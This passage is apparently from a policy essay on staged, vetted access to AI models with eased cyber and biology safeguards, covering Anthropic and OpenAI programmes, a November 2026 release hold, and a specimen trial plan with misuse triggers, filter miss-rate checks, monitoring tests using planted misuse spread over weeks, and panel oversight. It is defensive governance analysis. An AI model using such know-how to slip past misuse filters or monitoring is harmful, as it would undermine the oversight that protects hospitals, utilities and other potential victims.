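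Admission depends mostly on an applicant's identity and competence. A small testing firm applying for Anthropic's second tier needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work, such as a client reference. These requirements would stop an opportunist, but a patient criminal group could set up a firm and wait. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI weighs how much an applicant could improve security for others, which favours defenders whose fixes protect the most people.

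Anthropic's tiers cover its new models, so an organisation approved once can get access to steadily more capable ones, but at OpenAI even an organisation in the Red tier needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published at the model's launch on 5 November, describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That training should help prevent accidents by honest users.

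OpenAI's approach to Astra is stricter. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the model in August after its tests triggered safety procedures, then released it in September. The Blue tier gets Astra with the same safeguards as the public, and only the Red tier gets fewer refusals. A hospital security team that needs fewer refusals from the strongest model for defensive work may therefore have to apply for a tier designed for people who carry out attacks.

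In biology, safety depends more on vetting users. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind not to refuse advanced questions, so the model itself does little to restrict users once they have access. An older Anthropic document describes a similar exemption from its weapons classifiers. Staff vetted each user by hand, checking the organisation's legitimacy, its compliance with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information. Anthropic now has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, and approval for cyber work does not remove its biology safeguards.

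These programmes are staged but are not yet experiments. Neither company appears to have published a rival prediction, a comparison group, a date for reviewing its eased restrictions or a level of misuse that would lead it to reinstate them. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the terms describe no appeal for users who lose access.

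Anthropic publishes one numerical trigger with an automatic consequence, a limit on seats. If an organisation using the programming interface exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose the eased access until it is back within the limit. The company has also set 15 December as the date for stricter login rules in its lowest tier. So it can write precise rules in advance, and could do the same for misuse. But a trigger can be too blunt. Under the seat rule, adding one administrator too many could cut off a whole team during an incident.

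### The release hold of November 2026

In November, Anthropic came closer to acting on a safeguard trigger. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He added that the pause had pushed back some launches. In June, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model's cyber abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

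Amodei announced a separate training delay at the same time as the release hold. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The release hold has no end date and depends only on the classifiers improving.

A hold before release disrupts users much less than a later withdrawal, because nobody depends on the model yet. It is also rightly based on the quality of the safeguards. But Anthropic didn't publish the standard its classifiers failed to meet or how far short they fell. Outsiders therefore can't tell when the hold should end, and other developers can't adopt the same test. The hold also covers only new models, so it doesn't tighten any restriction that Anthropic has already eased.

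A company can also rewrite its own promises. In February, Anthropic weakened its pledge to halt work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures (Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). The November hold shows that a company may stop without a binding promise, but the people at risk can't count on that. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits. According to Slashdot, Amodei would also let government agencies block the release of models whose abilities grow faster than their safeguards.

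### A specimen plan

Suppose a developer lets its model find flaws in software but not write exploits for them, and is considering letting vetted companies use it to write exploits for flaws in their own products. Supporters expect these companies to patch faster, because a working exploit would convince busy engineers that a flaw is real. Sceptics expect no change, because the companies have too few engineers to patch faster. The plan below would test which prediction is right. It builds on the staggered admission study described earlier, and its numbers are illustrative.

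| Part of the plan | Terms |
|---|---|
| Predicted benefit | Companies with the eased model patch 50% of serious flaws within 90 days, compared with 40% of those without it |
| Rival prediction | Both groups patch 40% |
| Sample | 184 vetted companies; a lottery gives 92 access now, and the other 92 keep the ordinary safeguards |
| Where it runs | In a sealed environment on the developer's computers, on software the company has registered |
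| Misuse limit | No confirmed serious misuse, and a filter that misses at most 2% of the requests it should still block |
| Review date | Day 180; access ends that day unless a panel renews it |
| Who decides | A safety officer carries out the automatic actions; a panel with a majority from outside the company decides on renewal |
| Who can appeal | Any company that loses access, and any organisation that an attack could harm |

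The developer would also publish these triggers before the first company joined:

| Trigger | Result | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | One confirmed serious case, or a jailbreak rated high or critical on the severity scale | Close any account involved, stop exploit writing for everyone and re-examine all 92 companies; a second case ends the trial |
| Weaker filter | More than 30 of 2,100 new harmful test requests get through in a month | Retest within a week; restore the old filter if it fails again |
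| Accident | The model reaches a system outside the registered list | Disconnect that company at once; a second accident stops exploit writing for everyone |
| Missing benefit | Patching improves by less than 7 percentage points by day 180 | Access ends after 30 days' notice |
| Failed monitoring | Staff stop fewer than 14 of 40 planted misuse cases by day 90, or logs are missing for 24 hours | Stop exploit writing until monitoring works |
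| Newly capable model | The developer releases a stronger model or a major update | The eased setting stays on the old model until the new one passes the same tests |
| Restriction made pointless | An open-weight model writes exploits equally well | The panel decides within 14 days whether to ease the restriction further |

A single case of misuse sets off a strong response because misuse should be very rare. If 1 in 9,500 admitted companies is malicious, as in the earlier worked example, the chance that any of the 92 is malicious is about 1%. If vetting is ten times worse than that, the chance is about 9%. If the developer had thought there was a 10% chance that its vetting was that bad, one confirmed case would raise that estimate to about 50%.

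The filter trigger allows for chance. A filter with a true miss rate of 1% would let through more than 30 of 2,100 harmful requests about 2% of the time, while one with a true miss rate of 2% would do so about 96% of the time. But with a new set of requests every month, even the better filter would have about a 13% chance of failing at least once in six months, so the first action is only a retest.

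The benefit trigger would wrongly end some good easings. If the true improvement in patching is ten points, the trial has about an 80% chance of measuring a gain of at least seven. If there is no improvement, the chance is 2.5%. A true gain of five points would probably fail the test, so a developer that considers five points worthwhile would need about four times as many companies. The developer could also weight the two predictions as the duck managers did. Starting from 50% each, a measured gain of seven points would raise the probability of the optimistic prediction to 83%.

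The plan assumes that monitoring staff stop half of all misuse. If they do, they would fail the test of 40 planted cases about 2% of the time, compared with about 90% if they stop only a quarter. Testers would work inside the accounts of consenting companies, and half of the testers would spread their misuse over several weeks.

The trigger for new models matters because the developer will probably release at least one during the trial. Both groups would switch to the new model together, once it had passed the safeguard tests. The last trigger could lead the developer to loosen the restriction further, because a developer should reconsider a pointless restriction as promptly as it would respond to harm.

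The developer would have an incentive not to confirm misuse, since one confirmed case stops exploit writing. The plan could remove that incentive by counting any serious flag still unexplained after 14 days as a confirmed case. Outsiders would also need to see the records. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given the evaluators METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators with that access could check whether a trigger had been reached and tell the panel directly.

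The panel could have five members: the developer's head of safety, two outside evaluators, someone from a hospital or water company, and someone from a company in the trial. The developer could always tighten the restriction without asking the panel, but only the panel could extend the easing. The panel would publish its reasons, including any disagreement.

A company that lost access could appeal and would get an answer within two working days from someone who had taken no part in the decision. Its access would stay off during the appeal, because a malicious user would appeal too. A hospital that believed the developer had ignored a trigger could take its evidence to the panel, which would also have to reply within two working days.

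### What a reversal can undo

How much a reversal achieves depends on what the user has already received.

| What the user received | Can the developer reverse it? | What still limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the eased model | Yes, within minutes | Fast detection and a response that works at night |
| A working exploit | No | Fixing the flaw on every affected computer |
| Knowledge, such as a laboratory method | No | The skill, materials and money an attacker still needs |
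| The model's weights | No | Very little, since anyone can copy and change them |

A leaked exploit is partly reversible, because it stops working when users install a fix. A developer that records which flaws its model has exploited can warn the software's maker after discovering misuse, though attackers may still use the exploit before users install the patch. Biology has no equivalent of a quick patch, so a trigger that waits for confirmed misuse comes too late for the most dangerous laboratory methods. The developer needs its evidence before it eases restrictions on those methods. Staged access also can't include releasing the model's weights, because the developer couldn't withdraw them afterward.

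A developer should therefore start with the forms of access that give away the least. Anthropic does this when its users serve clients of their own. It accepts applications for managed services, in which a security firm's staff run the model and the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It also accepts some products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet products that let customers prompt the model themselves. The sealed environment in the specimen plan follows the same principle, since a company could learn that its software is vulnerable, and watch the exploit succeed, without receiving a copy. Some engineers would find this less useful, and a clever user might reconstruct the exploit from the results, but less would leave the developer's control.

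The small sample also limits harm. Admitting 92 companies instead of the 9,490 users in the earlier example cuts the expected number of malicious users by about 99%, if the same share of each group is malicious. But it delays the benefit to everyone else.

Withdrawing access also causes harm. A security team might lose the model halfway through an investigation, or find that its scanning tools no longer work. The longer an easing lasts, the more organisations will have dropped other tools or hired fewer analysts because of it. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June cut off vetted defenders along with everyone else. After the drug natalizumab was withdrawn, some patients were willing to accept its risks to get it back.

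The developer can weigh those costs against the risk of continuing access during a notice period. In the earlier example of a possible $5 billion attack, thirty days' notice would preserve about $1.6 million of benefit but add $8.2 million of expected harm if an attacker still had access. If ending access abruptly would also cost defenders $3 million in abandoned investigations and broken tools, notice is worth giving when the chance that an attacker still has access is below about 55%. For a possible $100 billion attack, that threshold falls to about 3%.

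How quickly a developer withdraws an easing should depend on the reason for withdrawing it. If the easing has only failed to show a benefit, defenders can have a month to finish their work. After serious misuse, the developer has to stop the dangerous function immediately, but it can leave scanning and log analysis running. Its own staff could also operate the model for any company under attack, so that the company still gets help without direct access. Admitted companies should practise working without the eased model before they need to.
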